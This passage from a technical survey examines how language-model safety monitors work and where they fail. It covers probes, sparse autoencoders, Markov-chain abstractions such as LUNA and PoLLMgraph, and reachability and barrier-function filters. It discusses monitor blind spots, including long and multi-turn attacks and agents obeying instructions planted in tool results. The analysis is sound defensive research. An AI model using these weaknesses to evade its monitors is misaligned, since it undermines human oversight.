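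But the model does not always use information that the lens can read. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. A monitor that read the word would have identified the passage's language correctly each time, but a controller that used the same swap to change the language of the continuation would have failed.

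*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar gap for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Probes could detect them, but attempts to correct them by changing the activations failed in all seven models. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers sometimes treat a linear probe's success as evidence that the network computes the concept the probe detects.

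The lens also describes only a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues usually use at most 25 tokens, and these never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance. There are more token directions than entries in an activation, so the same activation can be split into tokens in many ways. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of tokens are mostly unreadable. The lens finds words that the model is disposed to say, so a word like "shoot" would be as ambiguous in the lens's output as in the text.

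### Sparse autoencoders and competing explanations

Researchers who train a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches without labels for directions that people can interpret. Researchers train it to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They then look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". They hope that each feature stands for one concept, even though single neurons often respond to several.

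If the features were the concepts the model actually uses, training a second autoencoder on the same model should produce the same features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of features are shared between training runs with different random seeds. It also cites work in which random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, and work in which probes built on features did worse than plain logistic regression, the simple probe described above.

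*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), however, finds that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activation and predict the next token. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has a weak effect. Groups of them still cover much the same region of activation space in each run, but divide it up differently. A failure condition based on one unstable feature would therefore be hard to reproduce, but one based on the whole region might be reproducible.

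Explanations of how a network computes its answers have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied small trained networks and found many different parts of a single network that each fully reproduced its behaviour, as well as several incompatible explanations of what a given part was computing. All of them passed strict causal tests. Experiments like the spider swap can therefore support one explanation without ruling out other, incompatible ones.

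### New kinds of text

A reading with a fixed meaning should be as reliable in a long conversation as in a short one. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and conversations, then tested them on requests hidden in entire codebases. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the error rates of four probes.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
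|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Attention, which weights some tokens more | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |

Most of the 99 per cent comes from averaging, rather than from a change in what the activations mean in a long text. A harmful request of 100 tokens is one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects the average. The probe in the last row scores the worst short stretch instead, and it missed only 3.03 per cent of the long attacks without any training on long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

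Scoring a text by its highest-scoring stretch can also cause false alarms, because a long text has more stretches that could score high. A linear probe that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73 per cent of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.55 per cent of the long harmless prompts and 75.41 per cent of the harmless conversations about security.

The probe in the last row missed 26.25 per cent of conversations that become malicious over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 13.51 per cent, so the task is hard even for a system that reads the text. People can raise a monitor's error rate further by writing inputs specifically to evade it.

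### Updates to the model

Developers also change their models after a probe is in place. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused drops of that size in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, and AUROC ended up below 0.70 in 13.75 per cent. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57.1 per cent of tests on probes for personal information but only 7.9 per cent of tests on probes for refusals.

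The information had usually survived in a different direction. In a check of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. Every probe therefore needs to be retested after fine-tuning, but often does not need to be retrained.

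The arrangement of texts relative to one another seems to carry over best between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed example texts. These angles can be compared between models whose activations cannot, just as two maps with different grid references can show the same distances between towns.

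A probe trained on one model's angles worked on other models without retraining, and on average kept at least 85 per cent of the margin by which its AUROC exceeded the chance level of 0.5. For predicting the right answers to exam questions from the MMLU collection, AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959, but on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725. The TruthfulQA result keeps about 58 per cent of the margin above chance.

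### A probe compared with a speed sensor

A typical speed sensor in a car counts pulses as a toothed ring turns with the wheel. Engineers can calibrate it by driving a known distance in a known time, and they can calculate how much tyre wear will change its reading. It gives the wrong speed in some conditions, such as when the wheels spin on ice, but engineers know these conditions in advance and understand why they cause errors.

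Calibrating a probe is harder. A score of 0.82 means an 82 per cent chance of danger only if about 82 per cent of the requests with that score turn out to be dangerous, and this depends on how common dangerous requests are. Operators can instead choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a certain rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether such thresholds still keep false alarms below that rate on new tasks. The probes had to predict whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions planted in some of its tool results. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any of the safe runs.

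One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 when judged on individual runs. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. Another probe raised false alarms in 18.7 per cent of cases at a threshold meant to limit them to 10 per cent. Gao calculates that there would be about a 0.2 per cent chance of an excess this large if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test was small, with two fewer unsafe cases than Gao's minimum, and counting ten runs as one case is a strict standard.

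Statistics can bound a probe's false alarm rate. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases. The probability that more than 5 per cent of future safe cases will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ, which drops below 5 per cent at m = 59. So 59 safe cases are enough to bound the false alarm rate at 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, though the probe may still miss most attacks. The bound assumes that future cases come from the same distribution, which was not true in Gao's test. It also covers only one check per case. If each check has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, ten independent checks give a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

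The largest difference is what causes the reading. A car's motion turns the wheel, which produces the pulses, whatever anyone believes the speed to be. A model that receives only text computes its activations from that text, and as Gao points out, they cannot contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. If a user writes that the microwave contains a mug when it really contains a fork, no probe can detect the fork. The spider experiment showed that the activation affects the answer, but for an activation to work as a sensor reading, the state of the world must affect it.

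A probe fully supplies only one of the five properties, measurability, which the activations already had. It supplies a fixed meaning only for one version of the model and for texts like those in its tests, with an error rate that someone has to measure. For this reason, *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which uses such classifiers as barrier functions, makes its guarantees conditional on the classifiers capturing the intended safety property. The threshold lets engineers write down a failure set in advance, but the labels determine what it covers. A linear probe gives nearby activations similar scores, though two requests with the same score may have little else in common. The score is also not a sufficient state, because a conversation that scores 0.3 now may score 0.1 or 0.9 after the next message, depending on information the score leaves out.

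## Finite models built from activations

A probe scores a text at one moment. A finite transition model also estimates what is likely to come next.

In 2023, two teams with several members in common built such models. Xie and colleagues built Mosaic for machines with learned controllers. *LUNA*, by Song, Xie and colleagues, applied almost the same procedure to the activations of language models.

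### The procedure on machines

Xie and colleagues studied an adaptive cruise control, a fuel injection system and a chemical reactor, with nine learned controllers between them. They simulated each combination of system and controller 20,000 times with random inputs. They compressed the recorded states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They kept three directions and divided each into ten intervals, which gave a grid of 1,000 cells. They also rounded the controllers' commands to whole numbers, so that similar commands counted as the same action. They then counted the moves between cells under each action to build a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on the action at each step.

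Mosaic decides which cells are unsafe using requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as the 60 km/h speed limit. Each recorded state gets a margin, which is negative when the machine violates the requirement. Mosaic labels a cell unsafe if any recorded state in it has a margin below a chosen threshold. If the margins within a cell differ too much, a classifier learns a boundary between its safe and unsafe states and splits the cell. In a check on 1,000 runs per model, the cells' labels matched the actual states 86.0 per cent of the time for the cruise control and more than 99.9 per cent for the other two machines.

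While the machine runs, Mosaic looks up the current cell every five seconds. A program called a model checker uses the table of moves to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps. If that probability exceeds 80 per cent, a conventional controller takes over from the learned one.

Xie and colleagues ran 100 simulations per controller and measured how much of the time each machine met its safety requirement. With Mosaic, this share rose for five of the nine controllers, stayed the same for two and fell for two. The largest rise was for a neural network that kept the car at a safe distance 51.1 per cent of the time without Mosaic and 97.5 per cent with it. But the conventional controller reached 97.4 per cent on its own. The neural network with Mosaic also met the target for cruising speed about as often as the conventional controller did (64 and 65 per cent of the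 time), so Mosaic may have done little more here than hand control to the conventional controller.

It was more useful with another cruise controller. That controller's safety rose from 85.4 to 92.4 per cent, and it met the speed target slightly more often. Both decreases occurred in the fuel system, where the conventional controller was less safe (71.8 per cent) than the two neural networks it replaced (84.5 and 78.6 per cent).

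The models also helped with falsification, which is a search for inputs that make a machine violate its requirement. The search program simulates each candidate input and stops if it finds a violation. Otherwise, it keeps the input as a starting point for further search if the model checker calculates that the input probably leads towards unsafe cells. This method did best on 13 of the 16 combinations of controller and requirement. For one cruise controller, it found a violation in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for an established tool called Breach and 10 for random inputs.

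Falsification tolerates a poor model better than monitoring does. A violation counts only if it occurs in the full simulation, so an error in the table of moves wastes search time but can't produce a false result. In monitoring, the same error can cause a missed danger or a needless takeover.

### The procedure on activations

Song and colleagues recorded activations as language models processed texts from test collections. In Llama-7b, the activations of all layers total 131,072 numbers per token, so the team also began with principal component analysis. They then grouped the activations in two ways. The first used a grid like Mosaic's, with 3, 5 or 10 directions, each divided into 5, 10 or 15 intervals. The second kept 512 to 2,048 directions and used a clustering algorithm to sort the activations into 200 to 600 groups of nearby points.

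Counting the moves between groups gave a Markov chain. They also tried hidden Markov models, which treat the observed groups as imperfect signs of hidden states that form the Markov chain.

Nobody can write a requirement like a speed limit for these groups of activations, so LUNA adds a step called semantics binding, which gives each abstract state a score for how well a desired property holds there. On TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3 trained as a judge rates whether each whole answer is true. Every activation recorded during an answer gets that answer's rating, and a state's score is the average rating of its activations. For example, if true answers are rated 1 and false ones 0, a state with 60 activations from true answers and 40 from false ones has a score of 0.6.

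LUNA checks a new answer by averaging the scores of the states the answer passes through. In one example, a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The answer's average score was 0.04, and the state at the word "denser" scored only 0.01.

| Step | Mosaic | LUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulated runs of a machine | Activations recorded on test collections |
| Directions kept | 3 | 3 to 10 for grids, 512 to 2,048 for clusters |
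| What the move probabilities depend on | Current cell and action | Current abstract state |
| Source of the labels | A requirement on measured quantities | A rating of the whole answer, or none |
| Label of a mixed state | That of its worst member | The average of its members |
| Response to a warning | A conventional controller takes over | None |

The labels are the most important difference. Mosaic computes a separate margin for every recorded state, so a cell that contains both safe and unsafe states is too coarse and can be divided further. In LUNA, a score of 0.6 may also come from too coarse a division, or it may come from a point where the answers could still turn out true or false. For example, both true and false answers to the question about water vapour might begin with "Water". LUNA could hardly adopt Mosaic's rule of labelling a state by its worst member, because most common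 words occur in some false answer and nearly every state would count as unsafe.

LUNA's chain also has no actions, so it contains no estimate of what an intervention, such as an added instruction, would change. With Mosaic's table, by contrast, an engineer can compare what happens if the car brakes with what happens if it holds its speed.

The missing fallback is easier to add, because an operator can stop generating text or return a refusal. Song and colleagues mention rejecting the input as a response to an attack, but tested only detection.

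LUNA's check for false answers averages the scores of the states an answer has already visited, without using the move probabilities. It therefore resembles a probe that uses a lookup table instead of weights. For two other tasks, involving unusual texts and attacks, LUNA scores a text by the average probability of its moves, without a separate label. Mosaic's monitor uses its model to calculate the chance of reaching a bad state within a certain number of steps, but none of LUNA's checks calculates this.

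### How merged states distort the risk

Such a calculation is easy once the chain exists. Suppose it has a harmless abstract state, A, an unsafe one, C, and a third, B. From B, the text moves to A with probability 0.5, stays in B with probability 0.3 and moves to C with probability 0.2. It cannot move directly from A to C, so it can reach C from B within two steps only by moving there directly (0.2) or by staying in B for one step first (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The risk is therefore 0.26.

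This figure is right if all the activations in B have the same transition probabilities. But suppose B contains activations recorded after the words "mix it with", half of them from recipes and half from advice on cleaning with bleach. The recipes always move to A. The cleaning advice stays in B with probability 0.6 and moves to C, a recommendation to add an acid, with probability 0.4. The average probabilities for A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so counts of single moves can't reveal the mixture.

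The true two-step risk is zero for a recipe and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 for the cleaning advice. A monitor that intervenes when the risk exceeds 0.5 would never intervene in B, although it should in half the cases.

The estimate of 0.26 is also too low as an average, since the mean of 0 and 0.64 is 0.32. Any text still in B after one step must be cleaning advice, which has a 0.4 chance of moving to C next, but the merged model still uses 0.2. The gap grows over longer runs. If texts that reach A stay there, a text in B has a 0.29 chance (0.2/0.7) of ever reaching C under the merged model, while the true average is 0.5.

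The same error occurs in models of cars, but smaller cells reduce it because two cars with almost the same gap and closing speed will move almost identically if they brake equally hard. A language model, however, may continue differently from two nearly identical activations because of something earlier in the text. In the example of the two door codes, the digits were in the key-value cache, so a finer grid over the activations at the word "OK" would be unlikely to separate the two conversations usefully. Song and colleagues also tried combining up to three successive steps into one state, which retains a little history but not a code from many tokens earlier.

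Mosaic's method of splitting cells is also only a partial remedy, because it separates states by their current margin. Two states that are both safe now stay in the same cell even if only one is about to become unsafe.

### LUNA's detection scores

Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings on three tasks. The first was to detect sentences rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's. The second was to detect adversarial texts, in which someone has changed words to make the model err. The third, which they call hallucination detection, was to detect false answers to questions, generated code that fails its tests, and inaccurate summaries of code. The table gives the AUROC.

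| Task and dataset | Model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean AUROC of these | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style, SST-2 | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style, SST-2 | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial texts, AdvGLUE++ | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial texts, AdvGLUE++ | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
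| False answers, TruthfulQA | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Faulty code, HumanEval | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty code, MBPP | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Code summaries, CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Code summaries, TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The activations clearly contain some information about these properties, but the scores probably overstate how well LUNA would work in use. The means exclude the 36 to 80 per cent of settings in which the move probabilities did not differ significantly between normal and abnormal texts. The best scores are the highest of many attempts on the same data. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 0.90 may be partly due to luck, although the fifth-best setting there still reached 0.88.

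An operator would need to choose the settings without knowing these detection scores. Song and colleagues suggest using measures of the abstract model's quality, such as how closely each abstract state's score matches the scores of the activations in it. Their method found the best detection score on all four coding datasets, and 0.65 on TruthfulQA with Llama2-7b, where the best was 0.69. But they picked the measures based on correlation with the detection scores, so this is not an independent test.

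Some of the best results on adversarial texts came from grids with ten billion cells or more. The dataset has 11,484 texts, so even at a hundred tokens per text, at least 99.98 per cent of ten billion cells would be empty. The score therefore probably depends mostly on whether a text's moves between cells already occurred in the training data. This can help identify unusual texts, but it doesn't measure danger.

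### Separate chains for true and false answers

*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes more use of the transitions between states. Its method, PoLLMgraph, compresses activations to 1,024 directions and sorts them into 250 abstract states. The simpler version fits one Markov chain to true answers and another to false ones, then compares how probable a new answer's path through the states is under each chain.

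For example, suppose an answer passes through the states A, B and B. In the chain for true answers, the probability of moving from A to B is 0.2 and the probability of staying in B is 0.5, so the path has probability 0.1. In the chain for false answers, the same moves have probabilities 0.4 and 0.75, so the path has probability 0.3. If true and false answers are equally common and equally likely to start in A, the probability that this answer is false is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

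A second version uses a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states and counts how often each state occurs in true and false answers. Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on four 13-billion-parameter models. On TruthfulQA, with clustered states, the plain chains had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 and the hidden Markov models 0.83 to 0.88. Classifiers that used activations without modelling transitions reached at most 0.67 with the same labelled data. On HaluEval, which also contains questions with true and false answers, the hidden Markov models scored 0.71 to 0.75, while no competing method exceeded 0.67.

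Song and colleagues had found the opposite, since all their best settings used plain Markov chains. Two people worked on both papers. It is not clear why the results differ, but it may be because PoLLMgraph attaches the labels to the hidden states themselves.

PoLLMgraph's abstract states don't seem to mean the same thing in every subject. When Zhu and colleagues trained the method on topics such as law, health and finance and tested it on others, such as misquotations and the paranormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.75. The hidden Markov models scored 0.74 to 0.77 when trained on HaluEval and tested on TruthfulQA, still better than the competing methods.

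Its mistakes suggest that the states partly reflect how unusual a text is. It raised false alarms on correct answers about eating watermelon seeds and about Napoleon's height, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to rare combinations of words. It also failed to flag the claim that scientists are covering up the existence of parallel universes. They suggest that the method may classify answers to such open-ended questions as normal.

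The labels are also uncertain. They came from a version of GPT-3 trained as a judge, as in LUNA's test on TruthfulQA, so the AUROC measures agreement with another language model. Running code against a set of tests gives more reliable labels, but these did not always lead to good detection. LUNA's best score was 0.90 on HumanEval and only 0.73 on MBPP.

### A benchmark of simpler monitors

*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, the 2024 paper that expressed the doubt about transferring such methods, had six authors, five of whom had worked on LUNA. Its benchmark covers eight monitoring methods, eight language models and seven datasets, but none of the methods is a transition model.

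A pilot study first tested whether people and automated judges could recognise unsafe texts from their beginnings. People who read the first quarter of each text recognised about 88 per cent of false answers and 71 per cent of toxic texts, while automated judges recognised 64 and 78 per cent respectively. People recognised only 8 per cent of faulty code from the first quarter and 15 per cent from the first three quarters. The sample contained only texts known to be unsafe, so the study gives no false alarm rates, and a judge who called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent.

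The eight methods work as follows:

- One raises alarms at random, as a baseline.
- SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and checks whether they agree.
- The box-based method records the range of each neuron's values on known cases and raises an alarm when new values fall outside it.
- The quantitative method groups known activations into clusters and measures how far a new activation is from the nearest centre.
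- The other four use the average or maximum of either the probability of the chosen tokens or the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

Three of the measures come from work on monitors for other learned systems. Safety gain is the improvement in safety that a monitor brings, and residual hazard is what a perfect monitor would add to that. Availability cost is the loss of useful output. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are unsafe, and a monitor blocks 24 of these along with 14 harmless ones. If each answer counts equally, the safety gain is 0.24, the residual hazard 0.06 and the availability cost 0.14. (The benchmark scores availability on a different scale, on which the cost can exceed 1.)

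A method can easily achieve a high safety gain by raising many alarms. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, random alarms on LLaMA's answers had a safety gain of 0.12 and a residual hazard of 0.13, so they removed about half of the harm. The box-based method removed nearly all of it, with a gain of 0.24, but its availability cost was 1.39, compared with 0.72 for random alarms. An availability cost that high is about what one would expect if the method blocked almost every answer. The box-based method also had the highest safety gain on TruthfulQA, even though its AUROC was worse than guessing, at 0.40 for LLaMA and 0.30 for Alpaca.

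No method was best in every case. Average entropy had the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, with a mean of 0.76 over four models. The quantitative method was best at detecting toxic text from LLaMA and LLaMA2, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77. For faulty code from CodeLLaMA, maximum entropy was best on HumanEval with 0.79 but scored only 0.53 on MBPP, even though the model and type of task were the same. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

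*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* also covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 examples per dataset. On these models, entropy usually gave larger safety gains, while token probabilities usually gave a better AUROC and a lower availability cost.

The paper also tested combining five methods by picking one of their verdicts at random for each answer. On TruthfulQA with Vicuna, this gave a safety gain of 0.26, as high as the best of the five, and an AUROC of 0.81, higher than any of them. This is surprising because the five methods' safety gains average only 0.14, and a random choice among their verdicts should do about as well as the average. Chance or a difference in settings probably explains the result, so small differences between methods in this benchmark may not be meaningful. On MBPP, the same combination had an AUROC of 0.52.

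## Reachability and barrier functions inside a language model

LUNA and PoLLMgraph group many activations into one abstract state, which hides the differences between those activations. Reachability analysis and barrier functions avoid this by assigning a number to each individual state. Engineers can derive that number for a car from the equations of motion, whereas researchers studying a language model train a neural network to estimate it from labelled texts.

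### The value function for two cars

Let l(z) be the gap between the two cars in state z, so that the failure set is l(z) ≤ 0. The value function V gives the smallest gap that will occur between now and the end of a chosen period:

V(z) = min l, taken over the present step and all later ones.

The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V(z) ≤ 0.

The value depends on what the controller will do. At a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, full braking keeps the gap from shrinking below 2 metres, so V = 2. Without braking, the gap shrinks by 20 metres over two seconds, so V = 12 − 20 = −8. The same state is therefore outside the tube if the car brakes fully and inside it if the car doesn't brake. A tube computed without braking shows when someone has to act, while one computed with the best braking shows when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

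A program can compute V backwards from the end of a run. The smallest gap from now on is the smaller of the present gap and the smallest gap from the next step on, so V(zₜ) = min(l(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)).

### BRT-Align

In September 2025, Karnik and Bansal published BRT-Align, which they believe is the first use of reachability analysis for language model safety. The method uses the model's layer-20 activation at the newest token as the state. They assume greedy decoding, so a given text always continues the same way.

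A classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines failure. It takes the text so far and outputs a probability c that the text is offensive, and l is 0.5 − c. A text with c = 0.8 has l = −0.3 and lies in the failure set.

Karnik and Bansal trained a second network to estimate V from the activation, using two variants. The RL (reinforcement learning) variant uses the backward rule above, with a small discount for later steps. The Sample variant uses the value of l at the end of an answer as the target for every token in it. Suppose the answer is "You are a pig farmer", and l is 0.4 after each of the first three words, −0.2 after "pig" and 0.3 after "farmer". Ignoring the discount, the RL variant learns V = −0.2 for the first four words, because the text enters the failure set at "pig". The Sample variant learns 0.3 for all five.

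Unlike a car collision, which still counts even if the cars separate afterwards, an offensive sentence can become harmless with the next word.

BRT-Align calculates V for a model that nobody steers, like the car that nobody brakes. Steering may therefore still prevent an unsafe output when V is negative. When V is at or below a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the activation, up to a maximum length R, and keeps the one with the highest estimated V. The table shows the results on prompts from three datasets, along with the value of R for the RL variant.

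| Model | Inoffensive answers, unsteered | Inoffensive answers, RL | Offensive answers repaired, RL | Offensive answers repaired, Sample | Maximum change R | Longest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 96.8% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 100 | 80 |
| Llama2-7b | 90.1% | 95.9% | 73.1% | 70.6% | 120 | 3,024 |
| Ministral-8B | 92.5% | 96.6% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 80 | 218 |
| Falcon-7B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 54.0% | 28.6% | 120 | 117.5 |
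| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 98.3% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 4,000 | 14,144 |

BRT-Align repaired more offensive answers than two earlier steering methods on every model, except on Falcon-7B, where its Sample variant repaired slightly fewer than one of them. It was also faster than both. But Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to label the training data and score the results, and they chose R and the threshold using the test set of one of the three datasets.

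Steering may also make some harmless answers offensive. Qwen2-1.5B gave offensive answers to 8.0 per cent of prompts without steering. Repairing 84.8 per cent of these should leave about 1.2 per cent, but 3.2 per cent of the steered answers were offensive. The other four models have similar gaps. Steering may instead work less well on the datasets with the most offensive answers. The figures also come from different numbers of training runs.

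Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal, but the rule searches for the change that gives the highest V within the permitted length, even when a smaller change would suffice. On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the permitted change is longer than the longest activation they recorded. Some steered answers make little sense. When one prompt began "Regardless of your current feelings, how would", the steered model asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

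### Whether a flagged answer must turn out harmful

Karnik and Bansal write that a model whose future minimum of l is zero or less is "guaranteed to produce a harmful completion". This is true by definition if the actual future text is known. With greedy decoding, the full key-value cache and the newest token determine that text, so anyone could find the exact minimum by letting the model finish and running the classifier after each token. BRT-Align tries to predict the minimum earlier and with less computation, from one activation.

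That activation leaves out the rest of the cache, so the network has to give the two conversations about door codes nearly the same value, although they continue differently. At best, it can learn a value between the ones that would be right for each.

The label has the same problem, because the classifier reads the whole text so far. If an answer opened with an insult and has been polite for a hundred words, the classifier may still call it offensive, even though the newest activation may hardly reflect the insult. Similarly, if failure for the cars meant having touched at some point, the present gap would not be enough to detect it, and an engineer would add a variable that records whether they have touched.

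Their own measured error rates are also inconsistent with a guarantee. On Llama2-7b, the RL variant flagged 98.5 per cent of the answers that ended up offensive, but also 25.0 per cent of those that did not. For the Sample variant, the figures were 96.0 and 16.1 per cent. Because most answers are inoffensive, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. On BeaverTails, a collection of prompts about harmful topics, 14.1 per cent of Llama2-7b's answers were offensive. If the RL variant's rates hold there, then out of 1,000 answers it would flag 139 of the 141 offensive ones and 215 of the 859 others, so about 61 per cent of the flagged answers would be inoffensive.

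Some of these false alarms may be sentences like the one about the pig farmer. The RL variant is trained to flag such sentences, but the test counts them as safe because it is based only on the finished answer.

The monitor can still be useful as an early warning. In examples that Karnik and Bansal print, it raised the alarm several words before the insult. They report that the RL variant gives an average warning of 7 to 10 tokens. However, the averages they list (7.4 to 12.3 tokens, depending on the model) count the tokens from the start of the answer to the first alarm, not from the alarm to the offensive words.

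### Barrier functions and forward invariance

With a barrier function, an engineer does not need to predict the whole future. For the cars it was d − v²/(2a), written as b from here on because h now stands for an activation. The safe set is b ≥ 0, and the controller must obey the condition

rate of change of b ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the car may approach the boundary. If the condition always holds, b after t seconds is at least b(0)e^(−αt), which can't be negative if b(0) was not. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property called forward invariance.

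For a system that moves in steps, the condition becomes b(next) ≥ (1 − α)b(now), with α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.3 and b is now 10, b must be at least 7 at the next step and at least 4.9 at the step after that.

A safety filter based on a barrier function changes the proposed command as little as possible. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the standard form, in which the filter minimises the squared difference between the proposed command and the one it sends, subject to the barrier condition. For the car that must brake with at least 2.5 m/s² at a gap of 15 metres, the filter raises a proposed 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves 4 m/s² unchanged.

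Besides the condition, the proof for the cars requires that the car starts in the safe set, that it moves as the equations predict, and that some available command satisfies the condition in every safe state. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps b constant.

### Filtering tokens with a classifier

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, used this method to try to make a language model write only positive text. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The barrier function b is a classifier's positive score for the text minus the larger of its neutral and negative scores.

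Before the model picks a token, the filter appends each candidate to the text, runs the classifier, and removes the candidates that violate b(next) ≥ (1 − α)b(now). Suppose the text is "The hotel was lovely and the staff were", with b = 0.5, and there are three candidates:

| Token | Probability | b after adding it | Allowed at α = 0.3 (b ≥ 0.35) | Allowed at α = 0.8 (b ≥ 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
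| friendly | 50% | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| busy | 30% | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| rude | 20% | −0.4 | No | No |

The filter then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. At α = 0.8, "friendly" gets 62.5 per cent and "busy" 37.5 per cent. A later version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), proved that this is the smallest change to the probabilities that excludes every forbidden token, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ.

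The text so far is a sufficient state, and the effect of appending a token is known exactly. CBF-LLM therefore doesn't need to approximate the dynamics, which makes its logic sounder than that of the methods that use single activations. If b ≥ 0 for the starting text and every new token passes the filter, b stays at or above zero.

But the method has no equivalent of full braking. In some texts, every plausible next token might lower the score too much, and the filter would have to pick an implausible one or find none. The starting condition can also fail, because a user may open with a text that already scores −0.5. With α = 0.3, the next token must then raise the score to at least −0.35, which moves the text closer to the safe set but may still leave it outside. The 2024 paper states its theorem without a starting condition, and the 2025 version adds one.

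The classifier is the weakest part of the method. Miyaoka and Inoue assume that it accurately separates desirable from undesirable texts, but it was trained on whole texts and the filter applies it to unfinished ones. They acknowledge that it may judge "It is a nice day." correctly and "It is a" incorrectly. The filter may also be too cautious with texts that look undesirable only at first, they note, and they propose looking several tokens ahead.

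### A polytope of safe activations

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) defined the safe set over activations instead of text. Their method, SaP, uses a small learned layer to convert an activation into a list of features z. It then applies linear tests of the form φ·z ≤ ξ, where training sets the weights φ and the limit ξ. Each test is much like a linear probe. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP, states that an activation is safe if and only if it passes all the tests. The safe set is therefore a polytope, a region with flat sides.

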